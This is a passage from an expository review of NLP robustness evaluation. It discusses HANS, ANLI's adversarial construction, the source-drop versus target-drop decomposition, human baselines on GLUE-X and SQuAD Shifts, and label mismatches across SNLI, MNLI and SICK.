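The size of the fall from 84 to 55 depends on the mix of items in HANS. In the MNLI training set, 261 items, or about one in 1,500, contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. A model that used the heuristic whenever it applied, and was otherwise perfect, would lose 0.07 points on data with that mix and 50 points on HANS. Neither number estimates the loss in actual use, because paid workers wrote the MNLI hypotheses and the HANS sentences came from templates.

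People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers got 76% of a sample of HANS items right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. McCoy and colleagues had already excluded 105 of the 200 workers for getting at least one of ten simple control items wrong. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS items. Some of the items resemble sentences that psychologists have used to mislead readers.

### Three labels into two

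MNLI has three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. HANS has only two, entailment and non-entailment, because McCoy and colleagues often could not tell whether "neutral" or "contradiction" was right. If a judge helped an actor, for example, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests "neutral", but a reader would normally assume that the actor did not, which suggests "contradiction". To score a model trained on MNLI, they took its most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

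This merging can raise a score, because a model that answers "contradiction" where an annotator would have put "neutral" is wrong with three labels but right with two. It also changes the accuracy of random guessing, since a model that picked among the three labels at random would get 67% of the non-entailment items and 33% of the entailment items right.

The way the labels are merged can also lower a score. Suppose the correct answer is non-entailment, and a model assigns a probability of 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction. Its most probable label is entailment, so it gets the item wrong. If the researchers had added the neutral and contradiction probabilities before choosing, non-entailment would have had 60% and the model would have got the item right.

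McCoy and colleagues tried adding the probabilities and found little difference, because the models nearly always gave one label more than half the probability, which guarantees that the two methods agree. They also retrained the models on a version of MNLI with the two labels already merged. BERT's score went from 16% to 4% on the items where lexical overlap fails, and from 16% to 20% on those where the constituent heuristic fails. So merging could have distorted the HANS results, but it does not explain why the models did so badly.

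GLUE-X avoids the problem by pairing HANS with RTE, which already has only two classes, so a model trained on RTE needs no conversion. But Yang and colleagues then average the HANS score with scores from other tasks, so readers can't tell from the average whether the errors came from the half of HANS where the heuristics fail, which is what HANS was designed to show.

### A hundred copies of BERT

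The scores in the table come from one trained copy of each model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the training examples. They performed similarly on MNLI, with scores between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

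On HANS they were very different. The table gives their scores on non-entailment items, where the heuristics give the wrong answer.

| Type of item | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – distracting prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subsequence, all | 1 | 5 | 14 |
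| Constituent, all | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The copy of BERT in the original HANS experiment got none of the swapped sentences right, but the average copy gets 19% right and the best gets 66%. On lexical overlap as a whole, the original copy scored 16%, also below the average of 28%. Depending on which copy it happened to train, a team could have reported that BERT sometimes uses word order quite well or that it never does.

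This is further reason not to treat a single score as a fact about BERT, but BERT still did poorly. No copy scored more than 14% on the subsequence items or 24% on the constituent items, and the best score on lexical overlap was only 55%.

The variation reflects different ways of doing the task, not just noise around a single one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that some copies were relatively successful on lexical overlap and used syntax, while the rest behaved much like a bag of words. Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the two groups sit in separate basins of the loss landscape, which means that training had settled on two different kinds of solution. The groups could not be distinguished by their MNLI scores.

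Newer models did better on a similar test of overlap. In 2018 Naik and colleagues added "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses, which reduces the overlap with the premise without changing the right answer. InferSent, an older model, scored about 50% on the altered items. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports between 66% and 68% for RoBERTa, after tuning on the test's development data. RoBERTa scored about 91% on ordinary MNLI, however, so the added words still lowered its score by more than 20 points.

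### How ANLI produces low scores

To create ANLI, Nie and colleagues gave a paid writer a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the next two. If the model gave the wrong label, other people checked the item, which counted as valid if enough of them agreed on its label. The test set contains only valid items that the model got wrong.

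The first-round model was a BERT-Large trained on SNLI and MNLI. It scored 0% on the first-round test set, "by design", as Nie and colleagues put it. For the later rounds, they used groups of RoBERTa models that differed in their random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt. A RoBERTa model could therefore get some items right that another had got wrong, but it still scored only about 20% on each round, well below the 33% expected from guessing.

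Bowman points out that anyone could build a test from the errors of any model that ever makes a mistake. A very good model and a very bad one would each score zero on a test made from its own errors.

When a test is built from one model's errors, another model's score depends on how many of those errors it shares. Suppose that models A and B each get 90% of ordinary items right and that someone builds a test from the items A gets wrong. B scores 0% if it makes exactly the same errors as A, 50% if it makes half of them, and 90% if its errors are unrelated to A's, even though its accuracy on ordinary items is the same in all three cases.

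ANLI provides an example of this effect. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on MNLI, 90.9% to 86.7%. But on ANLI's second-round test set, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 19.3% and BERT scored 28.9%.

The data collection records from Nie and colleagues also show the effect of selection. In the second round, RoBERTa made confirmed errors on only 8.07% of the items that writers submitted. On the test set made from such errors, it was wrong 80.7% of the time. Even the 8% doesn't measure failure in ordinary use, because the writers were trying to fool the model, could see how close they had come, and earned a bonus when they succeeded.

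In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) produced a similarly large drop without any new text. They removed the easy items from MNLI's own evaluation set with a method called AFLite, which trains many weak classifiers on one model's internal representations of the text and discards the items the classifiers usually get right. Most of the 18 models tested scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The remaining items came from the same dataset, so the domain had not changed, and selection alone lowered most models' scores by at least 35 points.

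Human annotators had also disagreed more often on the items that remained after filtering. Bowman notes that, in the extreme case, one could build a test on which a careful person would score 0%, because careful people sometimes disagree with the majority label. ANLI is not close to that extreme, since its verification step removes many doubtful items, and an expert who examined 500 items from each round flagged only 3–4% as ambiguous or debatable.

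Doing better on adversarial tests also doesn't guarantee doing better on other unfamiliar text. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to write questions either to fool a model or in the ordinary way. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on varied datasets from other domains. This suggests that the two kinds of test don't measure a single general quality called robustness.

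### What the failures do establish

HANS is much less open to Bowman's objection than ANLI. McCoy and his co-authors chose its templates because the heuristics would fail on them, not because BERT had failed on them. BERT could have scored 100%, so its low score is evidence about the model.

The design also helps to identify why BERT failed. BERT got at least 95% of items right when a heuristic gave the correct answer and at most 16% right when it didn't, though both halves used much the same vocabulary. If the sentences were simply too hard, BERT should have made mistakes in both halves, as the online workers did. They got 75% of entailment items and 77% of non-entailment items right.

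McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, none of them actual test items. BERT's score rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed. Some of this gain probably came from memorizing templates, but on a separate set of short sentences making comparisons, BERT's score on items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%. On longer sentences it rose only from 26% to 33%. So BERT could learn to avoid the shortcut in at least some new cases, and training on MNLI had done too little to discourage it. It is accurate to say that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI often ignores the difference between a subject and an object, but saying that BERT cannot tell them apart would understate its ability.

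An average over ordinary text would have missed this, because one item in 1,500 hardly affects a score. That item may still matter a great deal to whoever depends on it. A company that uses a model to read contracts would want to know if the model treats "if the tenant defaults" as a statement that the tenant has defaulted. It could find out by testing the model on a few hundred well-chosen sentences, while a random sample of contract text might contain too few such cases to show the pattern.

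Adversarially collected data can also reveal weaknesses that researchers would not have thought of. Because Nie and colleagues used several RoBERTa models, the low scores on the later rounds probably reflect weaknesses that RoBERTa models share rather than quirks of one copy. Phang and colleagues found that ANLI was harder for every model they tested, including models that were not used to collect it. Only the largest DeBERTa models did better than chance on the last two rounds. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) labels the development items by the type of inference they require, so researchers can compare how models do on each type.

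These labels don't show how often a model fails on each kind of item. In the first round, 38% of the items that Nie and colleagues analysed involved numbers or quantities, but that share reflects what the writers tried as well as what the model found difficult. Calculating the failure rate on numbers would also require the numerical items that the model got right, which the test set leaves out. Bowman criticizes a paper that cited ANLI as evidence that language models ignore negation, but testing that claim would likewise require the items with negation that the model got right.

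Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, accept that high-scoring models can fail badly on simple cases and that expert-written diagnostic sets help researchers study particular failures. They object to building a general benchmark from examples that a particular model gets wrong. Such a benchmark can leave out skills that the model has already mastered, and another model can score highest on it by making different errors rather than fewer. So the disagreement is mostly about what researchers can conclude from a low score.

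| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| This model makes this kind of error | A challenge set, even a small one |
| A particular shortcut causes the error | A controlled set such as HANS, with items where the shortcut works and items where it fails |
| The model fails on a certain share of cases in use | A sample of text from that use, chosen without reference to any model's answers |
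| One model is more robust than another | A test that researchers did not build against either model or a close relative, with several training runs of each |
| Language models in general have the weakness | Tests of several current models, repeated as new ones appear |

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was meant to trick that model or one like it. For T5-large on ANLI, that would mean reporting that a model weaker than the best of 2021 scored near chance on items people had written to fool BERT and RoBERTa. A researcher could fairly conclude that T5-large shares many of those models' weaknesses. But the 53-point drop from MNLI would not show that T5-large gets two-thirds of ordinary inferences wrong, or how much accuracy it would lose on new text not written to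 defeat a model.

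## Whether the new test set is harder for everyone

A low score on new text could mean that the model is fragile or that the text is difficult. Telling which requires a second score on the same text. Calderon and colleagues got this score from models trained on the target dataset. Yang and colleagues got it by testing people on the GLUE-X targets. Miller, Krauth and colleagues had earlier tested people on new SQuAD-style questions in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020).

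### Splitting the source drop

Write each score with two letters, one for the domain that supplied the training data and one for the domain of the test. $SS$ is the source-trained model's score on the source, $ST$ is its score on the target, and $TT$ is the score on the target of the same kind of model trained there. Calderon and colleagues define

$$\text{source drop} = SS - ST, \qquad \text{target drop} = TT - ST, \qquad \text{in-domain difference} = SS - TT$$

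Adding and subtracting $TT$ in the source drop gives

$$SS - ST = (TT - ST) + (SS - TT)$$

so the source drop equals the target drop plus the in-domain difference. The in-domain difference doesn't involve $ST$ at all. It compares two models that each took a test in their own domain, so it can't reflect a failure to cope with new text, yet every point of it goes into the source drop. The same subtraction split BERT Base's 17.1-point loss on MSRpar into 8.2 points of harder text and 8.9 points of failure.

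In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on each of two target domains, B and C. Models trained on the target domains score 80 on B and 70 on C. The source drop is 15 for both targets, but the target drop, measured from the target-trained model's score, is 5 for B and −5 for C.

The model trained on C scores 85 on both A and B, 15 points higher than on C. But on A it scores 5 points lower than a model trained on A, a gap that the source drop does not reveal.

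| Shift | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Calderon and colleagues' name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A → C | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
| C → A | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C → B | −15 | −5 | −10 | No Challenge |

The names "Observed" and "Unobserved" refer to what a company can see when it deploys a model. It can calculate the source drop from a small labelled test, but it rarely has enough labelled target data to train a second model.

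A negative target drop is surprising because a model should do best where it trained. It can happen by chance, but Calderon and colleagues also describe a case where it would be expected. A model trained on elementary arithmetic may solve the few warm-up questions in a set of graduate problems, while a model trained on the graduate problems never learns even the elementary steps because the problems are too hard.

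The average source drop depends on which shifts are included. It is 15 over the two shifts out of A, which both lead to harder domains, and 0 over all four shifts in the table. The average target drop is 0 in both cases. A researcher who tested only on harder domains would therefore report a large source drop for a model that does as well on them, on average, as models trained on them.

This problem disappears if every domain in a study serves equally often as source and as target. Each domain's in-domain score then counts toward $SS$ as often as toward $TT$, so the differences between $SS$ and $TT$ sum to zero and the average source drop equals the average target drop. An evaluation on a single pair of domains usually runs in only one direction, so its two drops can differ.

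### Seven tasks and 14,000 shifts

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark on that plan, with five or six domains for each of seven tasks. Within a task, every domain has the same number of training examples, from 2,000 to 50,000 depending on the task. If the numbers differed, a domain with little training data would produce a weak target-trained model and look harder than it is. They also kept the mix of labels the same in every domain.

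They tested 12 fine-tuned models and nine larger models using in-context learning. Counting each model and set-up separately, they measured more than 14,000 shifts. The table gives F1 scores on four tasks for DeBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model with 435 million parameters. The last column gives the share of the variation in source drop that the in-domain difference accounts for, averaged over all the fine-tuned models on that task.

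| Task | Domains | Average drop | Worst source drop | Worst target drop | Share explained by in-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Six topics in SQuAD | 0.44 | 6.29 | 2.72 | 75% |
| NLI | Five genres of MNLI | 1.51 | 5.47 | 3.10 | 83% |
| Sentiment | Five kinds of Amazon product, and airlines | 2.11 | 9.60 | 10.25 | 34% |
| Aspect-based sentiment | Devices, laptops, restaurants, services, and a dataset called MAMs | 21.80 | 35.54 | 34.49 | 27% |

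Of the seven tasks, only aspect-based sentiment analysis has a large average drop. It involves finding the features a review mentions, such as a laptop's battery, and judging the writer's opinion of each. The other three tasks involve writing questions, summaries and titles, and T5-large's scores for similarity to a reference text fell by between 0.13 and 1.26 points on them.

In NLI, the in-domain difference accounts for 83% of the variation in source drop but only 6% of the variation in target drop. Calderon and colleagues infer that a large source drop usually means a move to a harder domain. Robustness studies tend to report only the source drop and to use challenge sets, which Calderon and colleagues regard as hard by design. They conclude that such studies overestimate the robustness problem, which they describe as "generally milder".

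They also explain why the source drop varies so much. If a study draws its sources and targets independently from the same pool of domains, $SS$ and $TT$ have the same variance, and expanding the variances of the two drops gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(SS - ST) - \mathrm{Var}(TT - ST) = 2\,\big[\mathrm{Cov}(TT, ST) - \mathrm{Cov}(SS, ST)\big]$$

The source drop therefore varies more than the target drop whenever a model's score on new text follows the difficulty of that text more closely than the model's score on the kind of text it was trained on. This was true of the fine-tuned NLI models, for which $ST$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with $TT$ and −0.28 with $SS$. So a model's score on a new MNLI genre could be predicted well from the difficulty of that genre, but not from its score on the genre it was trained on.

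### What the 83% leaves open

The 83% is the share of variation in source drop that the in-domain difference explains, and it doesn't measure how large the failures are. If every target drop in a study were 10 points, the in-domain difference would explain 100% of the variation in source drop, and every model would still fall 10 points short. Calderon and colleagues warn of this in an appendix.

The figure also follows almost entirely from the formula. The source drop is the sum of the in-domain difference and the target drop, so the in-domain difference must explain most of the variation if the target drop hardly varies. For the fine-tuned NLI models, the standard deviation was 3.06 points for the source drop and 1.29 for the target drop. If the target drop were unrelated to the in-domain difference, the share explained would be $1 - (1.29/3.06)^2$, or 82%. The figure therefore adds only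 that target drops in NLI were small and similar to one another, which the worst case of 3.10 points already shows.

Difficulty explains much less in the tasks where models lost the most. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, it accounts for 27% of the variation, and the worst target drop is about as large as the worst source drop. A model that has learned to pick out batteries and keyboards in laptop reviews may not recognise pasta as a feature of a restaurant. In ordinary sentiment analysis, RoBERTa-large had a worst source drop of 13.92 points and a worst target drop of 19.82, so the usual measure, source drop, understated the worst failure.

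The proportions of the four scenarios are also evidence against the view that early tests simply exaggerated how fragile models were. For the fine-tuned models, the Classic scenario, with both drops positive, was the most common and made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks. Many of the other positive target drops were Unobserved, meaning that the model fell short on an easier domain but its score did not visibly drop. The Observed scenario, in which the score drops even though the model performs well on the new domain, was less frequent and appeared in only half of the tasks. A source drop measured on an ordinary pair of domains could therefore make a model look more robust than it was, or less.

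The study's criticism of challenge sets is indirect, because the benchmark contains hardly any. Calderon and colleagues wanted natural changes of topic, so they left out adversarial items and most shifts to datasets with different annotation rules. They show that the source drop looks much worse than the target drop when only shifts to harder domains are considered, and they extend this to challenge sets by assuming these are harder in the same way.

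The NLI domains are genres of MNLI, and the question-answering domains are topics in SQuAD. BOSS excludes even MNLI's mismatched section, and by that standard these shifts would be too mild to test anything. Calderon and colleagues argue that if models lose points under such controlled conditions, they will lose more under complex ones. That is a good argument that the problem is real, but it makes their average losses something like a lower bound, so they can't show that the problem is mild.

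The larger drops came from the tasks that join separate collections. The sentiment benchmark adds airline reviews from another source to the Amazon reviews. The aspect-based benchmark combines MAMs, which Jiang and colleagues presented in 2019 as a "challenge dataset", with datasets from three years of a shared competition. Some of the 21.80 points may come from differences in how each team labelled its reviews. Any such effect would count in full towards the target drop.

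Calderon and colleagues tested one such difference, the share of questions that the passage does not answer. In their main study, they set this share at 20% for every topic in their version of SQuAD. When they restored the natural proportions, which ranged from 5% to 40%, DeBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.44 to 0.77, but its worst target drop rose from 2.72 to 15.84. They attribute the larger extremes to unanswerable questions being harder. Another likely reason is that a model trained on few unanswerable questions will try to answer too many of them in a topic where they are common, while a model trained on that topic will not. A target drop can thus be large because the two domains have different proportions of each label, even if the model reads both equally well.

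A target-trained model helps explain why similarity in meaning was a poor guide to how well T5-large did on the BOSS candidates. Those were raw scores, which mix difficulty with everything else. Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of domains by comparing their word frequencies. In sentiment analysis, the rank correlation between this distance and the source drop was 0.43, and with the target drop it was 0.73, so unfamiliar vocabulary predicted failure better once they had removed the effect of difficulty. The correlation with the target drop was 0.54 in aspect-based sentiment analysis, almost the same as with the source drop, and 0.38 in title writing. It was below 0.2 in the other four tasks, including NLI and question answering.

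### People on GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues recruited annotators through a crowdsourcing company, all with either an undergraduate degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. To put the annotators in a model's position, the team gave them basic instructions and a few source examples, then had them label 1,000 items from each unseen target dataset. Ten people labelled each SICK item, as the dataset's makers had done, and two labelled each item from the other datasets. After a trial round, the team set a minimum agreement for each task, and agreement averaged 0.857.

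Between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests, the human score fell about 7 points, from 87.10 to 80.14, while the score of ELECTRA-large, the best model, fell 14.56, from 89.18 to 74.62. The model therefore beat people only in distribution. Yang and colleagues point out that more than 20 models had beaten the human score on the GLUE leaderboard, but none beat the human average on GLUE-X. If the human loss measures how much harder the out-of-distribution tests are, then about half of the model's loss comes from that added difficulty and the rest from the model itself.

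The measurement of the human loss is flawed, though. Yang and colleagues describe hiring people only for the target datasets. The source average of 87.10 probably comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which reported the same figure for GLUE. That average covers nine tasks, including WNLI, a common-sense test on which people scored 95.9 and which GLUE-X leaves out. Without WNLI, the average would be about 85.9, and the human loss would shrink to under 6 points.

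The two groups of people also worked under different conditions. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers without special training, showed them 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority vote of five on up to 500 items. They call their result a conservative estimate. On CoLA, the grammar task, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3. If the graduates who labelled the GLUE-X targets had also labelled the sources, they might have scored higher there and so shown a larger drop on the targets. But a majority vote of five corrects mistakes that two annotators would leave in, which raises the source score.

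The table compares Nangia and Bowman's source scores with Yang and colleagues' target scores. The model's source scores come from GLUE's validation data and the human scores come from its test data, so small differences mean little. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, as are the source scores for STS-B.

| Source | People, source | People, targets | ELECTRA-large, source | ELECTRA-large, targets |
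|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 97.8 | 92.4 | 97.3 | 94.7 |
| MNLI (inference) | 92.0 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 76.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 93.6 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 78.7 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 91.2 | 81.1 | 93.7 | 80.4 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 83.6 | 79.3 | 92.6 | 70.0 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 70.0 | 78.5 | 89.8 | 77.2 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 92.7 | 80.3 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 66.4 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 37.9 |

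The averages mask very different results. On sentiment, people lost 5.4 points and ELECTRA-large lost 2.6. On similarity, people lost 12.4 points and the model lost 6.9. By this measure, the model was more robust than people on both tasks, and easy test sets alone don't explain its small losses.

Models also outscored people on the targets for three of the eight tasks. ELECTRA-large was ahead on sentiment and similarity, and T5-large scored 81.72 on QNLI's target against 81.10 for people. With 1,000 items from a dataset, a human score of about 80 has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so QNLI and similarity are close to ties.

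Acceptability accounts for 48% of people's lead over ELECTRA-large, the best model, on the targets. Summed over the eight tasks, people were 44.2 points ahead, and 21.1 of those points came from acceptability. The target for that task is an unusual set of sentences, which Yang and colleagues made from high-school English exams by filling each blank with a right or a wrong answer. Without acceptability, the average lead falls from 5.5 points to 3.3.

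People scored 8.5 points higher on QQP's targets than on QQP itself. QQP holds pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman could not find short instructions that matched the labels, and they lacked the material QQP's makers had used. Their workers had to guess the labelling rules from 20 examples, while the models learned them from 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, human accuracy on QQP rose from 80.4% to 89.4%.

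On the source datasets, ELECTRA-large led people by about 26 points summed over the eight tasks, but about 20 of those points came from QQP. On the other seven tasks, it led by less than a point on average. Much of what the model lost outside GLUE may therefore have been the advantage of knowing how QQP was labelled, which people never had.

Yang and colleagues also changed the human scores for three tasks while revising the paper. One version gives the human average on the targets as 81.3 in the introduction and 80.14 in the results. An older row of scores in an appendix averages 81.3 and differs from the newer row only on RTE, MRPC and QQP, which they noted in a footnote they were still adjusting. The largest change was on QQP, where the human score fell from 85.43 to 78.46, cutting the human lead over ELECTRA-large from 8.2 points to 1.2. The results section still gives the human advantage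 as "at least" 6.69%, which is the gap from the old average. Yang and colleagues corrected the introduction to 80.1 in the version published at a 2023 conference.

Doubts about human scores extend beyond GLUE-X. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that the human baselines of several benchmarks are unreliable. For example, the human score on RTE in SuperGLUE is based on the majority vote of five workers. A majority vote is also an odd standard for "human performance", since it reflects the judgment of a small group rather than an individual reader.

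### The same readers on old and new questions

Miller and colleagues avoided several of these problems by testing the same small group of people on the source and on every target. They made SQuAD Shifts, the collection that was left out of BOSS as the least challenging. It has four test sets, each with roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions, on text from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. The team closely copied the original SQuAD procedure, including the workers' instructions, the screen they used, their pay and the length of the passages. They meant to change only the kind of text.

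Scores might also fall on any new test because researchers had compared models on the same SQuAD test for years and might have kept the ones that happened to suit it. The new Wikipedia set was a check for this, and more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard scored only 1.5 points lower on it on average. Better models lost slightly more, but each extra point on the old test still corresponded to about 0.92 extra points on the new one. This gain didn't level off among the best models, as it would have if recent progress had come from suiting the old test.

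To set the human score, the graduate students and postdocs on the team each practised on 500 training questions and compared their answers with the official ones. They then answered about 1,000 questions from SQuAD and about 1,000 from each new set. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the overlap in words between an answer and the reference answer. BiDAF predates BERT, and XLNet-123 is a variant of XLNet.

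| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon | Fall from new Wikipedia to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 0.3 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 10.6 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 6.5 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 10.0 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 20.3 |

People scored 0.1 points lower on the *Times* than on SQuAD, 2.9 lower on Reddit and 3.0 lower on Amazon. The models scored 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points lower on average. People also scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions, so nearly all of their drop on Amazon seems to come from the new questions rather than the change of text. Compared with the new Wikipedia set, product reviews lowered people's scores by about 0.3 points and BERT-Large's by 10.

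Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new questions were harder. They compared the types of answer, the difference in grammar between each question and the sentence that answers it, and the reasoning required, which they labelled by hand for 192 questions per set. They then predicted each model's score on a new set by weighting its scores on each kind of SQuAD question to match the proportions in the new set. Differences in answer type and grammar explained a small part of the drops in score, and differences in reasoning explained almost none.

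This is better evidence of a lack of robustness than GLUE-X provides, because the rules for answering stayed the same and the same readers did about equally well on both kinds of text, while the models did much worse. It also shows that the size of the drop depends heavily on which text a study treats as new. DeBERTa-large lost an average of 0.44 points between topics within Wikipedia, whereas the typical SQuAD model lost 14 to 17 on Reddit and Amazon. The models differ, but BERT-Large is strong enough to suggest that Calderon and colleagues would have found larger drops in question answering if they had tested text from outside Wikipedia.

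The overall SQuAD Shifts result also looks less reassuring when split by source. BERT-Large lost under 7 points on average, but its losses were 1.9 points on Wikipedia, 2.1 on the *Times*, 11.5 on Reddit and 11.9 on Amazon. T5-large's loss of about 4 points may likewise combine almost no loss on half the collection with a noticeable one on the other half. The test was also hard enough to separate models, since BiDAF lost twice as much as BERT-Large on Amazon reviews. Pretrained models were more robust than their predecessors but still much less robust than people.

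The human comparison has weaknesses here as well. The readers were a few of the researchers who had designed the tests. They had presumably read thousands of product reviews, so they were used to this kind of text, though not to answering SQuAD questions about it. No one trained a model on Amazon questions alone, so it isn't clear how many of the lost points such a model would have recovered. It should have recovered some, since Delphi, a model trained on six question-answering datasets including SQuAD, beat every SQuAD-only model on both Reddit and Amazon, though it remained below people. Most other models trained on the extra data gained little or nothing.

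Comparisons between datasets from different teams are harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues note that human scores on SQuAD and NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, differ by 10 points. In the BOSS experiments, T5-large scored about 29 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. If people also lose 10 points, about a third of that drop may have little to do with the model.

### Where the two yardsticks disagree

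Something can be hard for a reader and easy for a trained model. BERT scored 84 on MNLI and about 55 on HANS, a source drop of 29 points. People scored 92 on MNLI and 76 on HANS, which suggests that HANS is 16 points harder and that BERT's own failure accounts for only 13. But when McCoy and his co-authors added HANS-like items to the training data, BERT scored 100. With that as $TT$, HANS is 16 points *easier* than MNLI, and the target drop is 45:

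$$84 - 55 = (100 - 55) + (84 - 100)$$

People find HANS hard because some of its sentences mislead a hurried reader. HANS is easy for a model trained on it because the sentences come from 30 templates. The source drop on HANS was therefore smaller than the target drop, the opposite of what Calderon and colleagues expect of challenge sets in general. Not all of the 45 points can be blamed on a lack of robustness, since the retrained model's perfect score probably comes partly from memorizing templates. Any target-trained model can learn quirks of its dataset, which raises $TT$ and makes the source-trained model look worse.

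Which measure to use depends on its purpose. A company deciding whether to pay for labelled data from a new domain needs the target drop, which estimates how much that data would improve the model's performance there. A comparison with people is more useful for finding out whether a competent reader could find the answers.

Differences in labelling rules also affect the two measures differently. In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 film reviews carry a label that the source dataset's rules would not give them. A model trained on the film reviews learns to give those labels, so the disagreement adds as many as 15 points to the target drop. A person who has seen only source examples will miss many of the same 150 reviews, so subtracting the human loss from the model's loss removes part of the disagreement. How much it removes depends on how closely that person follows the source's rules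 rather than their own sense of the words.

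## Whether the two datasets mean the same thing by their labels

Neither a target-trained model nor a human reader can show how many of a model's errors are really disagreements about labels. To find out, someone would have to take items from the target dataset and label them again by the source's rules. Let $m$ be the share of items whose label changes, $a$ the model's accuracy by the source's rules, and $b$ its accuracy by the target's own labels. The model can be right by one set of labels and wrong by the other only where the two differ, so

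$$|a - b| \le m$$

In the invented film dataset, $m$ is 15%, and the mismatch lowers the score by the full 15 points only if the model follows the source's rules on every review whose label changes. A mismatch can also raise the score, because a model that breaks the source's rules may happen to give the target's label.

Yang and colleagues required matching label names for GLUE-X, but the labels can still differ in meaning, because annotators on two projects can use the same names and sort the same text differently.

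### Contradiction in SNLI, MNLI and SICK

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both, and tested them across the two datasets and on SICK, a set of about 10,000 sentence pairs. The table gives the accuracy of BERT-Base, the best of the six.

| Trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on MNLI | Tested on SICK |
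|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

*MonaLog* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that a program that always gave SICK's most common label would score 56.4 on the SICK test set, while a BERT-Base trained on SICK scored 86.7. The target drop is therefore about 30 points, and SICK is only slightly harder than SNLI for a model that has learned SICK's labels.

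SNLI and SICK both draw on Flickr photo captions, although SICK also includes descriptions of videos. The MNLI-trained BERT scored 25 points lower on SICK than on SNLI, and the type of text can hardly explain that gap. Most of it must come from how SICK's makers built the sentence pairs or how their annotators labelled them.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at a few of the errors and concluded that contradiction means something narrower in SICK than in SNLI. In SNLI, two sentences contradict each other if they describe different states of affairs. In SICK, contradiction is closer to logical impossibility. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves, and the other describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The SNLI-trained BERT labeled the pair a contradiction, which it would be if both sentences described the same child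 at the same moment. SICK's label is neutral, since there could be two children.

The difference does not come from the instructions to annotators. Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, describe the labelling schemes of SICK, SNLI and MNLI as very similar, and all three projects relied on ordinary people's judgement. But SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis about the same photo as the premise, while SICK's annotators did not know where the sentences came from, so they probably had to decide for themselves whether the two sentences described one scene.

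SICK's labels are inconsistent about whether the two sentences in a pair describe the same scene. SICK labels a cowboy and a cowgirl riding around a barrel as neutral, which allows for two scenes, but a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide as a contradiction, which assumes one. A model that applies either assumption consistently will get one of these pairs wrong.

Some of BERT's errors on SICK would be errors under any labeling rule. The MNLI-trained model labeled a sentence about a dark-haired child as entailed by one about a blond child. The SNLI-trained model failed to label "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as a contradiction.

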